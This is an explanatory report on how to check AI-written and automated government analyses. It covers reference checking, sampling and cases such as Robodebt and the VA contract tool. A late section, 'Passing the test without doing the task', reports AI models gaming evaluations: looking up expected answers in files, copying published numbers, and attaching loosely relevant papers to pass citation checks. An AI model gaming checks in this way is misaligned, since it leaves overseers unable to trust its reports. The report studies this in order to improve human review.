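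Software that detects AI-written text is a poor substitute for checking a report's references. George notes that the detectors are imperfect and that false accusations can damage reputations. Even a perfect detector wouldn't show whether the references are correct, since models often get them right and people sometimes give false ones.

If the source exists, the checker needs to find the passage that supports the claim. One sentence can contain several claims, and a source may support only some of them. "Grants in three countries cut dropout by two points, mainly among girls" contains four: the number of countries, the direction of the effect, its size and who benefited. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that one of the real articles the health department seems to have meant was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners. The department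 had cited it for a claim about how adolescents make decisions.

Crosscheck's own article has similar problems on a smaller scale. Its summary states that a judge "found" that the policy was built on citations that do not exist, but the ruling is more cautious and relies on one side's lawyer. The article also attributes a sentence about the grants to one appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, when the District Court was quoting a decision by another, the Ninth Circuit. Neither mistake affects the article's main argument, but checking only that the ruling exists would miss both.

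A language model can help by finding the relevant passage and flagging claims that seem to go beyond it, but a person needs to check its verdicts too. When Kohler and colleagues had a model explain why rebuilt analyses went wrong, human auditors disagreed with about a third of the verdicts they checked. Judging whether a passage supports a claim is a different task and may be easier, but a similar error rate would rule out using the model unsupervised. The safest use is to have the model quote the passage, which a person can then compare with the source in a minute or two.

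A source can support a claim and still be weak evidence for a decision. The American law reserves three-quarters of the pregnancy-prevention money for copying programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The health department acknowledged in its own notice that there were almost no standards for teaching body literacy. Seven genuine articles about how bodies work would not have met the law's requirement, because none would have been an evaluation of a programme. Software can check references against lists of retracted papers, which is worth doing because journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023. But someone who knows the field has to judge whether a study's design, size and participants suit the decision.

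Checking references won't reveal evidence that the report leaves out, so the checker has to do a new search, starting with recent systematic reviews and then looking specifically for studies that found no effect or the opposite one. The ruling gives two examples from the grantees' statements, which the government did not rebut. The health department had apparently ignored a large body of evidence against the idea that birth control causes later infertility. It also hadn't addressed evidence that teaching only abstinence generally fails to delay sex or reduce teenage pregnancy.

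Software is good at such searches if the user doesn't reveal the expected answer. A tool asked for studies showing that grants reduce dropout will return those studies. It is better to ask what happened to dropout where governments introduced grants, and then compare the results with the report's references.

Finally, the checker should see whether the numbers follow from the sources, by recalculating percentages and looking for changes of unit, year or population. For example, iAfrica reports that Deloitte refunded $290,000 of the $440,000 it had charged the Australian government. But according to Newsday (2025), the contract was worth 440,000 Australian dollars, which is about 290,000 US dollars. The reported refund therefore seems to be the full price converted to US dollars.

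If a report includes its own data analysis, a coding agent can rerun it, provided the checker withholds the report so that the agent can't copy its figures.

### How many references should a checker open?

An official with an hour to spare might open ten references at random. In the South African draft, 61 of the 67 were not among the known inventions. The chance that the first one opened is among those 61 is 61/67. If it is, 60 of the remaining 66 are too, and so on down to 52 of 58 for the tenth. The chance that the official finds no invented reference is

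61/67 × 60/66 × … × 52/58 ≈ 0.36,

so the chance of finding at least one is about 64%. The same calculation for ENISA's report starts at 466/492 and gives about 42%.

| References opened at random | Chance of finding an invented one (South Africa, 6 of 67) | Chance of finding a wrong one (ENISA, 26 of 492) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 42% |
| 20 | 89% | 67% |
| 50 | Over 99% | 94% |

An official would have to open 26 references in the South African draft, and 53 in ENISA's report, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that is wrong. ENISA's list is seven times as long but needs only about twice as many checks, because the chance depends mainly on the share of references that are wrong. If Article One missed some invented references in the South African draft, slightly fewer than 26 would be enough.

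Finding no problems in ten references is thus weak evidence that the whole list is sound. But if the official finds even one invented reference, they can stop sampling and send the report back, because it strongly suggests that nobody opened the sources before publication.

Random sampling works badly when errors are concentrated in one part of a report. Suppose the health department's seven citations had been part of a list of 100, with no errors among the other 93. Ten random checks would have had only a 42% chance of finding any of the five faulty citations. Opening the seven that supported the new requirement would have taken less work and found all five. A model may also be most likely to invent references where the evidence is thinnest, because it has few real papers to cite when instructed to support a claim.

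### When a sample isn't enough

Every reference should get the existence check because it takes little time. At three minutes each, one person could look up South Africa's 67 references in under three and a half hours. ENISA's 492 would take about 25 hours, but software can confirm most of them, and a person can check the rest.

Comparing every claim with its source takes much longer, so it makes more sense to check a sample. Suppose a checker picks 60 of a report's 300 claims at random and finds proper support for all of them. If 13 of the 300 were unsupported, a sample of that size would still miss all 13 about one time in 20. A ministry could reasonably accept that risk for background material, such as the history of a grant scheme.

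The claims that determine a decision need stricter checking than the rest of the report. Suppose 5% of a report's claims are unsupported and the decision depends on five claims. If errors are spread evenly, the chance that at least one of the five is unsupported is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A checker should therefore apply every check to all five, however well the rest of the report did in a sample. An official can identify these claims by asking which ones would change the recommendation if they were false.

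Every claim needs checking if the first checks turn up an invented or seriously misused source, or if the law requires the whole report to rest on evidence. The same applies when a decision would be hard to reverse and nobody can say which claims it depends on.

Authors who have to remove an invented reference should also delete the claim it supported and check whether the recommendation still follows. They should restore the claim only if a new search for evidence on both sides supports it. Finding a real paper that fits the same sentence is not enough, because with enough searching they can find one for almost any claim, including a false one.

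## What has gone wrong when tools were trusted too early?

Any reader can look up an invented reference, but a wrong calculation may show only in its effects, such as a cancelled rail contract or a letter demanding money that the recipient doesn't owe. In four cases, investigators, researchers or journalists have worked out what a tool did and how people came to rely on it. Only the most recent, a program written for the US Department of Veterans Affairs in 2025, used a language model. Google Flu Trends was an early, simple form of machine learning. The other two, a British financial model and an Australian debt-collection scheme based on dividing a year's income by 26, involved no AI.

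### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate how much flu there was in the United States before the official figures came out. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, tracks the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but publishes its figures a week or two late. Google's engineers compared these figures with the use of 50 million common search terms and kept the 45 terms that together followed the figures most closely. A formula then turned the share of searches using those terms into an estimated share of doctor visits.

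The evidence at launch was weaker than it looked. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures for weeks in 2007 and 2008 that the engineers had held back from the fitting. But those weeks covered little more than one winter, and correlation only measures whether two series rise and fall together. Estimates that were exactly double the CDC's figures every week would have a perfect correlation of 1.

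Choosing from 50 million terms also made it easy to find ones that matched flu trends by accident. Searches about high-school basketball rise in winter, as flu does, and the engineers had to remove them by hand. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes the first version as partly a detector of winter. The tool missed swine flu, which arrived out of season in spring 2009, and Google then revised the formula.

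In February 2013 the journal Nature reported that Google Flu Trends was estimating more than double the CDC's figure for the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They also compared it with a simple baseline, a check that had been missing. A projection from the time of year and two-week-old CDC figures had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information. Lazer and colleagues think Google could have largely fixed the tool by regularly correcting it with the CDC's figures.

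"The Parable of Google Flu" suggests that changes to Google's search engine may have caused some of the error in Google Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate doctor visits for flu. Google had started suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Suppose 1,000 people used to search for flu terms for every 200 who saw a doctor. If the new suggestions led 2,000 people to search and the same 200 saw a doctor, the old formula would estimate 400 visits.

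It is hard to find a decision that the overestimates made worse, because the CDC never stopped collecting doctors' reports. Those reports also made the fault easy to discover. The main harm was probably to the tool itself, which Google stopped publishing in 2015.

### The West Coast rail franchise

In August 2012 the British Department for Transport chose FirstGroup over Virgin to run trains on the main line from London to Glasgow. The winner would pay the government an agreed amount each year for more than a decade. A company that promised too much might walk away when money ran short, so the department required a loan from the bidder's parent company to help cover shortfalls. Riskier bids required larger loans. Officials calculated the loan's size with a spreadsheet called the GDP Resilience Model, which estimated how a bidder's finances would hold up in a weak economy.

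The model's results were in constant prices, with inflation removed, but officials treated them as cash amounts, so the loans were far too small. At 2.5% inflation, £100 million in 2010 prices is £141 million in 2024 money. The appendices to the Laidlaw Inquiry's report, by the businessman Sam Laidlaw, show that parts of the calculation also used different assumptions about the economy. The department's risk adjustments used a 1.8% fall in revenue for each 1% fall in national income, while the model used 1.4%. If national income is 5% below plan, a company with £1 billion in revenue loses £90 million under the first assumption and £70 million under the second.

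There was little evidence that the model was ready to use. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) lists inadequate quality assurance, unclear responsibilities and stretched resources. Ordinary verification was missing. A second analyst who wrote down the units of every figure would probably have caught the inflation error in a day. The bidders couldn't catch it because the guidance they received didn't give them enough information to calculate the loan themselves.

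Virgin took the department to court, and officials found the errors while preparing their defence. On 3 October the transport secretary cancelled the competition because of what the Laidlaw Inquiry calls "significant technical flaws". Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more.

Besides the problem with the spreadsheet, officials had used their own discretion in setting the final loans and had treated the two bidders inconsistently. According to the UK Parliament's *Cancellation of InterCity West Coast franchise competition report published*, MPs wanted to know why ministers and senior officials had been misled about the calculation, and asked the department to find out whether anyone had manipulated the outcome.

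The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review the models that departments relied on. In 2013 he reported that roughly 500 of them could seriously affect a department's work if they failed. He recommended that each of these have a named senior person responsible for it throughout its life. His review led to the AQuA Book, the official guidance on checking analysis.

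### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits from people who had earned more than they reported. Benefits there depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year or for a period of work longer than a fortnight. The scheme divided this total evenly between the fortnights, then calculated how much benefit the person should have received.

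Suppose somebody earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100. The person's yearly income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight with a job | $2,000 | $1,000 |
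| Income in each fortnight without a job | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due in each fortnight without a job | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights without a job | $6,500 | $650 |

This person reported everything correctly and received $6,500, but the calculation produces a debt of $6,500 − $650 = $5,850. The method was accurate for someone who earned a steady $1,000 every fortnight, because the average equalled each fortnight's income, but it was badly wrong for many people who moved in and out of work and needed benefits in between.

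The department had some reason to trust the data, because comparing tax records with reported income does find people who have been overpaid. Officials had done this for years, but only as the start of an inquiry. Officers would then talk to the recipient, examine the file and ask employers for details, according to extracts from the royal commission's report published by Self-Employed Australia. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure themselves or have the debt raised automatically, potentially with a 10% penalty.

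The department could have tested the scheme with little effort. Its files contained old cases in which officers had obtained payslips, so it could have averaged the income in a few hundred of them and counted the false debts. The scheme also needed a legal check. According to Mortgage Business, the commissioner remarked on how little interest there seemed to have been in whether it was lawful.

Recipients discovered the fault first because they knew what they had earned. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept averaging incomes for almost three more years, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The government stopped in November 2019, when a legal challenge succeeded.

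The government raised a total of $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or about $2,000 each. It agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

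### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk. He joined the review at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) on 17 March. By the next day he had a first version of a tool to find contracts the VA could cancel, ProPublica reported that June.

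The program gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model extracted details such as the contract's total value, then decided whether the contract was "munchable", mainly by judging whether it directly supported patient care. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

No test result supported the tool at launch. Lavingia revised the instructions after looking at early output, but ProPublica found that every clarification based on a past mistake dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Such corrections make a tool flag more contracts, whether or not the extra flags are right. The model couldn't find any details of one contract, but treated it as administrative and flagged it anyway. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients.

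The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Adding up these values would have exposed the error, because they come to about $37 billion. The Department of Veterans Affairs had said earlier that month that all of its roughly 90,000 contracts were worth about $67 billion, so about 1% of the contracts would have accounted for more than half of the money. A public database already held the correct values. Staff who knew the hospitals could also have tested the flags by judging 100 contracts without seeing the tool's answers.

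The errors became public because a source gave ProPublica the code and the list of flagged contracts. Lavingia admitted there were mistakes, but said VA staff had corrected the values and he would never recommend following the tool's output directly. VA officials said employees reviewed every cancellation several times.

ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research. The tool may not have caused these cancellations, because the VA was already cutting contracts before Lavingia arrived. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the VA's inspector general counted 435 terminated contract actions, another 100 that the VA terminated and later reinstated, and $10.6 million in settlement costs. Two senators had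 asked for the inspector general's review partly because of concern about algorithms, but the article reports no finding on the tool.

The inspector general found that officials were rushing reviews before the tool existed. On 21 February, VA officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions, or one every 38 seconds across the department. Four days later, senior advisers and DOGE ordered the terminations before some reviews were finished. Contracting staff generally followed the purchasing rules, but a human review at that speed could hardly have caught many of the tool's mistakes.

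### How a tool comes to be trusted too early

In three of these cases, somebody replaced the information they needed with information that was easier to get. Google used searches to estimate illness, Robodebt used a yearly total to estimate fortnightly income, and Lavingia's program used a contract's opening pages to judge the whole document. People adopt such substitutes because they often work at first, as searches did for flu.

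DOGE also used a convenient measure for its public list of savings. It counted a contract's total value, minus the money already committed, as the amount saved by ending it. For one contract, this came to about $1.76 billion, according to Military Times' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion by terminating a military health IT* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that nobody had terminated that contract and nothing had been saved.

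A substitute measure can also stop working after it passes a test. Flu Trends passed its test, but Google had changed its search engine by 2013. The tool could not detect the change because its only input was search data.

Using a tool can also change its data. After Lavingia published his code, VA contractors asked him how to avoid being cut. A contractor who knows that the program reads only the first few pages can put "direct patient care" in the opening paragraph, and the tool would then sort contracts by how well the contractors understood it. Robodebt could similarly have produced data that made it look accurate. Some people paid because they no longer had payslips from years earlier, and an official who counted those payments as proof of overpayment would have concluded that the scheme was working.

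Exact figures made the results look better founded than they were. If the department knows only that a person earned $26,000 in a year and claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, the true debt in the example could be anything from nothing (if they earned all the money before claiming) to $6,500 (if they earned it evenly over the fortnights on benefits and reported none of it). A notice for $5,850 looks as if it is based on a record of what the person earned and when. An official who saw the full range instead would have had to ask for payslips.

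It can also be unclear who is responsible for checking a tool's output and acting on it. Lavingia said that he only delivered a list and that VA employees made the decisions, but people inside the VA told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final ones. Robodebt moved the work of checking to recipients, who had the least power to obtain records from a former employer. Automation bias may have contributed, but an official can also pass on a machine's output without believing it, simply by assuming that somebody else will check it.

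### Would people have done better?

In defence of these tools, people make mistakes too, and waiting for tests has drawbacks. CDC reports are always late, Australian officers could never have investigated every mismatch by hand, and VA staff were not going to read 90,000 contracts in 30 days. In the West Coast case, officials' own discretion added to the errors in the spreadsheet. We know about these four cases because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often an untested tool turns out to be fine.

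There is good evidence that simple formulas can beat expert judgement. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared the two on questions about health and behaviour, such as diagnoses and the success of treatment. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did clearly better in only a small minority of the studies. This is a reason to use formulas that have done well in such comparisons, but not to trust a formula that hasn't been tested this way.

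A department could settle the question for a particular tool by assigning cases at random, so that staff decide some with the tool and others without it. Reviewers who don't know which cases were decided with the tool would then count the mistakes, including false debts and missed ones, and record how long each decision took. Lazer and colleagues made a simpler comparison for flu, using past data instead of random assignment. The best option was to combine Flu Trends with the CDC's figures, and a debate about whether to keep or scrap Flu Trends would have missed that.

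A 2026 dispute over automating benefit claims, rather than over a forecast or simulation, shows how hard the question is to answer without such a comparison. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* describes a VA tool, introduced in December 2021, that gathers veterans' records and summarises medical evidence. The VA counted about 66,000 evidence-collection errors in the 2021 fiscal year and more than 329,000 in 2026. Employees have complained that the tool misses key details, while the VA says there is no evidence that it causes errors.

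A fivefold increase is alarming, but the VA also handled many more claims after Congress widened eligibility in 2022. Volume alone wouldn't explain why reviewers have been sending back a growing share of the decisions they see, but newer staff or more complicated claims might. If the VA had introduced the tool in randomly chosen offices first, it could now compare their error rates with those of the other offices.

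The cost of delay can be estimated too. Suppose a tool saves $2 million a month if it works and does $10 million of harm a month if it doesn't, and a three-month test would reliably tell which. Testing a sound tool forgoes $6 million in savings. Launching a faulty one untested does $120 million of harm if nobody stops it for a year. Testing is therefore the better choice if the chance of a serious fault is above 6 ÷ (6 + 120), or about 5%.

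If people would notice the fault and switch the tool off within a week, the harm is only about $2.5 million, and the delay is justified only if the chance of a fault is above 6 ÷ (6 + 2.5), or about 71%. The argument for launching early is therefore reasonable for a tool such as a weekly flu estimate, which officials can compare with doctors' reports two weeks later. The argument was very weak for Robodebt, which sent out false debts for more than four years, most of them after recipients had publicly explained what was wrong.

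## Can human reviewers or other AI systems catch the errors?

The usual safeguard for an untested tool is to have a person review its output before anyone acts on it. VA officials cited human review when defending their contract cancellations. Review helps only if the reviewer notices wrong outputs and is willing to overrule them. Researchers can measure whether people do this by giving them advice that the researchers know is wrong.

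### How often do people accept wrong advice?

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet had a few seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadet then saw a recommendation, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

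When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier pictures, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. As a share of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, switches to wrong advice made up 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public. The first pair of figures is more useful to an official who wants to know how often a reviewer will let an error through.

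Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates distrust. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, roughly the number of easy trials in which cadets received any AI advice. It therefore seems to count cadets as rejecting the advice even when they were already right, the AI agreed with them, and they kept their answer.

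West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better, though the researchers acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets also got 77% of their practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public. Someone who is right 52% of the time on a two-way choice is nearly guessing and has good reason to take advice.

Officials often can't check an AI's answer against a guide within seconds, as the cadets could, and they may use a tool for months without learning which of its answers were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied what happens without such feedback. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to defend a particular answer to each. In the first four discussions, the assistant was always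 right for some participants and always wrong for others.

When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the assistant that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had been wrong 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no clear difference between them. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so participants had little knowledge to draw on. Officials reading about their own field would have more, but they rarely find out that a particular sentence in a long report was false.

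Wrong advice can also remove the doubt that would make a reviewer look something up. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment by researchers at three French and Italian universities. When people had access to AI advice, the share who said "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying people for correct answers barely helped. Accuracy fell because the AI gave wrong answers in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that AI advice usually makes people less accurate.

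### What makes reviewers more careful?

Participants in both the cadet and the student experiments answered before they saw the advice, so they had their own answers to compare it with. A reviewer who starts by reading a finished draft lacks that comparison. An official can't form a view on 300 claims in advance, but can write down the expected size and direction of the main result before opening the report. A large gap between the expected and reported results would then need an explanation.

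Reviewers are also less likely to correct an error when doing so takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In a ministry, correcting one number can mean rewriting the recommendation that depends on it, so a reviewer as rushed as those at the VA can do little except accept the AI's answer.

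Expertise seems to help, at least on familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Where such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. Many of the other studies used online workers who earn more by finishing quickly, so their results may reflect haste as much as trust in machines.

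A model's explanation of its output is less reliable than it looks. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that explanations that are simplistic or demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make people verify the output themselves work better. For example, a reviewer can check a quoted passage with a page number against the source, but may have to take the model's account of why it reached its conclusion on trust.

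Telling reviewers how well a tool has been tested can affect whether they change their answers. Cadets switched answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true, but if a ministry wrongly calls a tool "validated", its most careful reviewers will scrutinise the advice less.

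Disclosing a chatbot's conflict of interest may do little to reduce its influence. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two investment funds, one clearly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as influential when participants knew it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers paid to persuade also steered people, but less effectively.

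### An AI that out-argued champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, compared AI with stronger human competition. Online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes.

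The debaters moved ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. The AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. Groups of persuaders that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

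For an official, feeling well informed after reading an AI-written report is therefore weak evidence that the report is right. This is another reason to start by checking the claims that determine the recommendation.

The experiment doesn't show that officials would accept a false report. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade, whereas an official usually asks it to summarise. The participants were giving political opinions, and nobody asked them to look for errors or compare a document with its sources. Knowledge of the issue offered some protection, but the AI still had a 5.4-point advantage over human persuaders among better-informed participants, compared with 7.0 points among less-informed ones.

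The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This is more reassuring about public opinion than about a decision a minister signs the same day, before the effect has had time to fade.

The finding matters most when a reviewer questions the chatbot that wrote the report. If the reviewer asks "Are you sure?" about a claim, the chatbot can generate ten more arguments in seconds, and some of them may also be false. Opening the source takes longer, but it lets the reviewer check the claim without arguing with the chatbot.

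### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a way to use AI without exposing the reviewer to its advice. It works for questions with two possible answers:

1. A person and an AI answer separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The procedure can reach the correct answer in three ways:

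- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168.

The total is about 83%, compared with 80% for the AI alone and 78% for a majority vote among three people. The first person and the AI disagree 38% of the time, so the procedure needs 1.38 people per question on average. A majority vote needs 2.42, even if the third person answers only when the first two disagree.

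The procedure also limits the damage from a bad AI. If the AI were no better than a coin toss, the result would be right 70% of the time, the same as one person working alone. This is useful for a ministry that doesn't yet know how good its tool is.

Berger and colleagues tested the idea by recombining people's and machines' answers from six earlier studies. Two of these covered geopolitical forecasts. On 52 questions from a forecasting competition, the procedure was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and needed 28% fewer human judgements. On 422 questions from ForecastBench, it was 4.5 points more accurate.

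However, the AI alone did better than the procedure in all six studies. People and the AI made some of the same errors, and people overruled the AI too often when it was right. If only accuracy mattered, the forecasters should have used the AI alone. The procedure makes more sense if the law requires a person to approve each decision, or if nobody has yet measured the AI's accuracy on the questions at hand.

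The human forecasters were also members of the public recruited online, and the AI on ForecastBench was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Newer systems roughly match superforecasters, so giving an ordinary forecaster the deciding vote might reduce accuracy more today, though an experienced analyst might reduce it less.

A ministry could try the procedure on an AI-written report by turning each important claim into a yes-or-no question about whether the cited source supports it. The second person should see only the disputed claims and their sources, without knowing which answer came from the AI. In the recombined data, the second person answered without seeing the AI's arguments, so the results don't apply to someone who reads them first. The procedure would still miss errors on which the first person and the AI agree. That happens on 6% of questions in the example above, and it would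 happen more often if the two tended to make the same mistakes.

### Using one model to grade another

Human review is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models as reviewers. The prompt contains the original task, the work to review and a list of criteria, and the model writes comments and a score. It can also compare two pieces of work and pick the better one. If the prompt includes a correct answer, the model mostly has to compare the work with that answer. Otherwise, it has to rely on its own knowledge, which may contain the error it is supposed to find.

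*LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models from Raw Time-Series* (Shrikant, Andelfinger and Cai, 2026) uses ChatGPT-5.1 to grade simulations. ChatGPT reads a description of the simulation, then lists and weights the behaviours the simulation should show. It writes code to plot the results, describes the plots and scores each behaviour from 0 to 1. It then checks its own scores for consistency and combines them into a weighted average.

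In one test, the system judged whether 50 snapshots of simulated flocks showed three kinds of group behaviour. Its estimates were about as good as giving the correct label a probability of 76–86%, depending on the behaviour, compared with about 50% for guessing. People supplied the correct labels, so this is fair evidence that the system can interpret plots of a flock.

It is much weaker evidence that the system can tell whether a policy simulation is credible. The system's check is closer to verification than validation, because it compares a simulation's output with a description of what the simulation should do and needs no real-world data. A model of school dropout could therefore score highly for behaving as its developers expect, even if real pupils behave differently.

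The weighted average can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a simulation scores 1 on behaviours with a combined weight of 0.9, and 0 on the remaining one because it lets the number of pupils fall below zero. Its total is still 0.9, although no minister should use it. The consistency check may not help if ChatGPT-5.1 misread the description at the start, because the same model sets the criteria, gives the marks and reviews them.

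Models used as judges also tend to give higher scores to models whose answers resemble their own, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found. If a ministry used one model to write a report and a closely related model to review it, the report could therefore score well partly because the two models are similar. Giving the reviewer a plain list of claims and sources would remove the influence of prose style, but the reviewer could still miss an error that both models make.

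### When two checkers miss the same error

Suppose an AI checker misses 10% of the errors in a set of reports, and a ministry adds a second checker that also misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will miss 10% of what the first missed, so only 1% of the errors will get past both. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 6% will get through. For 1,000 errors, the results are:

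| Second checker | Errors it would miss alone | Errors that get past both checkers |
|---|---|---|
| AI with unrelated mistakes | 100 | 10 |
| AI with similar mistakes | 100 | 60 |
| Person with unrelated mistakes | 300 | 30 |

The person in the last row misses three times as many errors as either AI, but is still a better second checker than the AI whose mistakes are similar to the first checker's, because the person finds more of the 100 errors that the first checker missed. A ministry that chose its second checker by overall accuracy would therefore choose the wrong one.

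Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two random wrong answers would match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

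This 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, while the 60% in the invented example is the chance that the second is wrong when the first is. A ministry can measure the latter directly by inserting 200 known errors into old reports, running both checkers and counting how many errors each one misses and how many both miss. The inserted errors should resemble real ones, since a test with only false dates would show little about whether the checkers catch misused studies.

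Adding more AI reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Gao and Xiao's pilot, the 150 analysts were almost as divided after AI peer review as before it. Each extra checker also raises false alarms, which take up time people could spend on real errors.

### Passing the test without doing the task

An AI system can also meet a reviewer's criteria without doing the work they are supposed to measure. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, found in June 2026 that its estimate of the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's cheating.

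A model's score can depend on how the tester counts answers the model looked up. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tests, 20 of them by finding the expected answers in a file. Its score is 60% if the tester counts those 20 as successes, 40% if the tester counts them as failures, and 50% (40 of 80) if the tester leaves them out. Without the file, the model might have solved all 20 or none of them, so its real ability on these tests could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

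The coding agents that copied published numbers did something similar, and a reviewer who compared only the final numbers would have passed them.

Written reports can have the same problem. If a ministry rejects every claim without a reference, the writing model can satisfy the rule by attaching a real paper on roughly the right subject. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because repeated revision against fixed criteria favours whatever passes. The ministry can make this harder by keeping some checks out of the writing model's instructions and having a person open a few sources that the AI reviewer has approved.

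### Which errors does each reviewer catch best?

| Reviewer | Catches best | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Invented references, wrong sums and impossible values | Real sources that don't support the claim |
| Language model | Coding mistakes, contradictions between distant pages and claims that go beyond a quoted passage | Errors it shares with the model that did the work |
| Subject specialist | Weak studies, missing evidence and unsuitable methods | Small slips deep in a long document |
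| Person with direct knowledge of the case | False facts about their own income, contract or building | Errors in national totals or statistical methods |

People with direct knowledge, such as Robodebt's recipients and the VA's hospital staff, can see that a program's output is wrong without understanding the program. They are also the easiest to overlook, because they often have no role in the review.

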